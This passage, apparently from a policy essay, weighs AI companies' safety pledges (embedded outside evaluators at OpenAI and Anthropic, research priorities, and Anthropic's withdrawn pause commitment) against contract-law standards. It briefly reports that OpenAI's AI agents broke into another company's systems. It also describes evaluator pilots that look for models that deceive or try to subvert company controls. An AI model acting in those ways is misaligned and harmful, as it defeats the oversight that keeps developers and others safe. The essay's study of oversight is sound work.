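A company that earned a point may have done very little. The points don't measure money or staff, so a small programme can score as well as a huge one. The scorers also gave credit for constructive steps even if the company contradicted them elsewhere. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. On the watermarking pledge, 14 companies received full marks, many because they made no audio or image models for the pledge to cover.

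The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because a company that signed in July 2023 and carried on as before could have scored well. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done about each commitment, and six answered. Wang and colleagues report that she found evidence of investment in safety research, but her main source was the companies' own brief replies.

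A company accused of breaking this pledge would have two good defences. It could point to its published research and argue that the pledge was too vague to break. A strict New York judge would probably accept the vagueness argument. Even Wang and colleagues, who had to turn the wording into a scoring system, ask what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or protecting children.

On the public evidence, no signatory has clearly broken this pledge, but that conclusion deserves very little confidence because the evidence could hardly have shown a breach. A company that did no research on societal risks would be in breach on almost any reading, but even Apple's score does not establish that it did none. Whether a company that did some research is in breach depends on budgets that nobody outside the company has seen.

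### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Altman soon made the same pledge for OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes similar access at Anthropic, where evaluators could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Neither company seems to have set a date.

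Altman's pledge looks like a promise of a result, because he described the access that outsiders would have, not an attempt to arrange it. A company controls its own buildings and computer systems, so it can hardly argue that success was uncertain. It does need evaluators who will accept its terms, so a judge following *Ford v. Cotesworth* might require only reasonable diligence in the negotiations. That would not excuse a company that offered much less access than it had promised.

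By early October, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A few weeks earlier, more than 100 researchers and others had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter opposing this kind of relationship. They wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and to keep full editorial control. The letter doesn't bind Anthropic, but it is useful evidence of what people in the field mean by "independent". Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

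OpenAI took longer. In October, it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce assess AI models for risks, and Goodfire studies the models' internal workings. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*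 describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

This is real access, but narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation.

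Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable.

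OpenAI's best defence is that the programme has only just started. It told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time", and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It could add that "employee-like" is imprecise, since few employees can see everything. But most employees can talk to colleagues without asking permission.

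ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the pilot to the White House accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord, but satisfying the accord wouldn't discharge Altman's earlier, more demanding pledge. A promisee owed employee-like access could refuse to treat limited access as full performance, just as MUR could refuse euros.

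The deadline for OpenAI to provide the rest can only be estimated. Anthropic took about a month to name one evaluator, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce four. Two to three months therefore seems a reasonable time for the first agreements, and both companies met it. Wider access may take longer, because a company has to protect trade secrets and may want to learn from a trial. If Apollo's four-month pilot began on 16 November, it would end in mid-March 2027. Another 65 days to negotiate the next agreements would put the deadline at about 20 May 2027, roughly eight months after the pledge.

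A judge could easily choose an earlier date. Altman made his pledge soon after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and urgency shortens what counts as a reasonable time. A review at Anthropic also suggests that a company can arrange deep access fairly quickly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for a report published on 5 November.

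The review had taken longer to arrange, however. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had started arranging it earlier in the year. He also said the review was separate from the pledge to embed evaluators, so Anthropic can't count it as performance of that pledge. The review would still make it harder for Anthropic to argue later that such access was impractical.

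As of late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both started in time, but neither had finished. Neither was in breach, and that verdict is fairly secure because so little time had passed. OpenAI would probably be in breach if it declared its pilot full performance of Altman's pledge, or let the pilot lapse without offering more. Anthropic's position depends on how much access Accenture gets and whether a business partner counts as an independent evaluator.

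### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* summarises the policy as testing each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and holding back a model that is too risky until the company has sufficient safeguards. Anthropic also promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

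Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional. The company had no duty to pause until it had a model that its safeguards could not adequately cover, but then it had to stop more or less at once. The best-efforts test barely applies, because the company would either pause or carry on. There is no clear evidence that the condition was met before Anthropic changed the policy.

The remaining test is repudiation. A company that promises to stop in certain circumstances, and then announces that it won't necessarily do so, has said that it may not perform. If Anthropic had no right to change the policy, the promisee could have treated the February announcement as a breach that day, without waiting for a dangerous model. Williston's view that a promise not to do something can be permanent would also help the promisee.

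Anthropic's best defence is that the policy was always open to amendment, and its earlier conduct supports this. In 2023 it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". An ASL, or AI Safety Level, was a level of risk with matching protections. In October 2024 it revised how these levels worked. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections, and Obsolete complained that the company had still not publicly defined level 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4, though Obsolete pointed out that the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023.

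By 2026, anyone relying on the pause had good reason to know that Anthropic revised its commitments. Under *Asmus*, the Pacific Bell case, the promise also had to last a reasonable time and end on reasonable notice. It had lasted about 29 months, which seems long enough.

Whether Anthropic gave adequate notice is more doubtful. In the level 4 episode, its main version history did not explicitly mention removing the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed the change. The February 2026 rewrite was much easier for the public to see. But if Anthropic announced it only as it took effect, a judge applying *Asmus* might ask whether anyone had time to respond.

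A harder objection is that a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing is expensive, so it protects nobody if Anthropic can remove it whenever competition raises the cost. A promisee could argue that Anthropic used its power to amend in bad faith because it defeated the pledge's purpose. Anthropic could answer that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on, and that judges don't use good faith to override a right the promisor expressly reserved. This answer is probably good enough, though it would be much weaker if Anthropic knew in February that it would soon have to pause.

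Later events have made this a practical worry. In a November report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for much of the gain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her view is one reading of the rewritten policy, and it doesn't establish that the old policy would have required a pause. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood against the policy.

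The change was more likely a permitted amendment than a repudiation, by perhaps two to one. But an amendment applies only to the future. If Anthropic kept developing a model before February 2026 that its safeguards could not adequately cover, it broke its promise, and the later amendment would not cure that breach.

### What would change each verdict

A fairly small set of documents could settle most of the doubt about each pledge. The verdicts in the table are analogies to contract law, based on public evidence up to late November 2026.

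| Pledge | Verdict | Confidence | Record that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | Not yet due, but early effort probably fell short | Moderate | Quarterly compute allocations since July 2023, by team and purpose |
| Priority for research on societal risks | No breach shown | Very low | Research budgets and staff numbers before and after each company signed |
| Embedded evaluators | Started in time, not yet complete | Fairly high for now | The full access agreements, and OpenAI's plans for after the pilots |
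| Anthropic's pause | Probably a permitted amendment | Moderate to low | The policy's terms on amendment, and internal risk assessments from the months before February 2026 |
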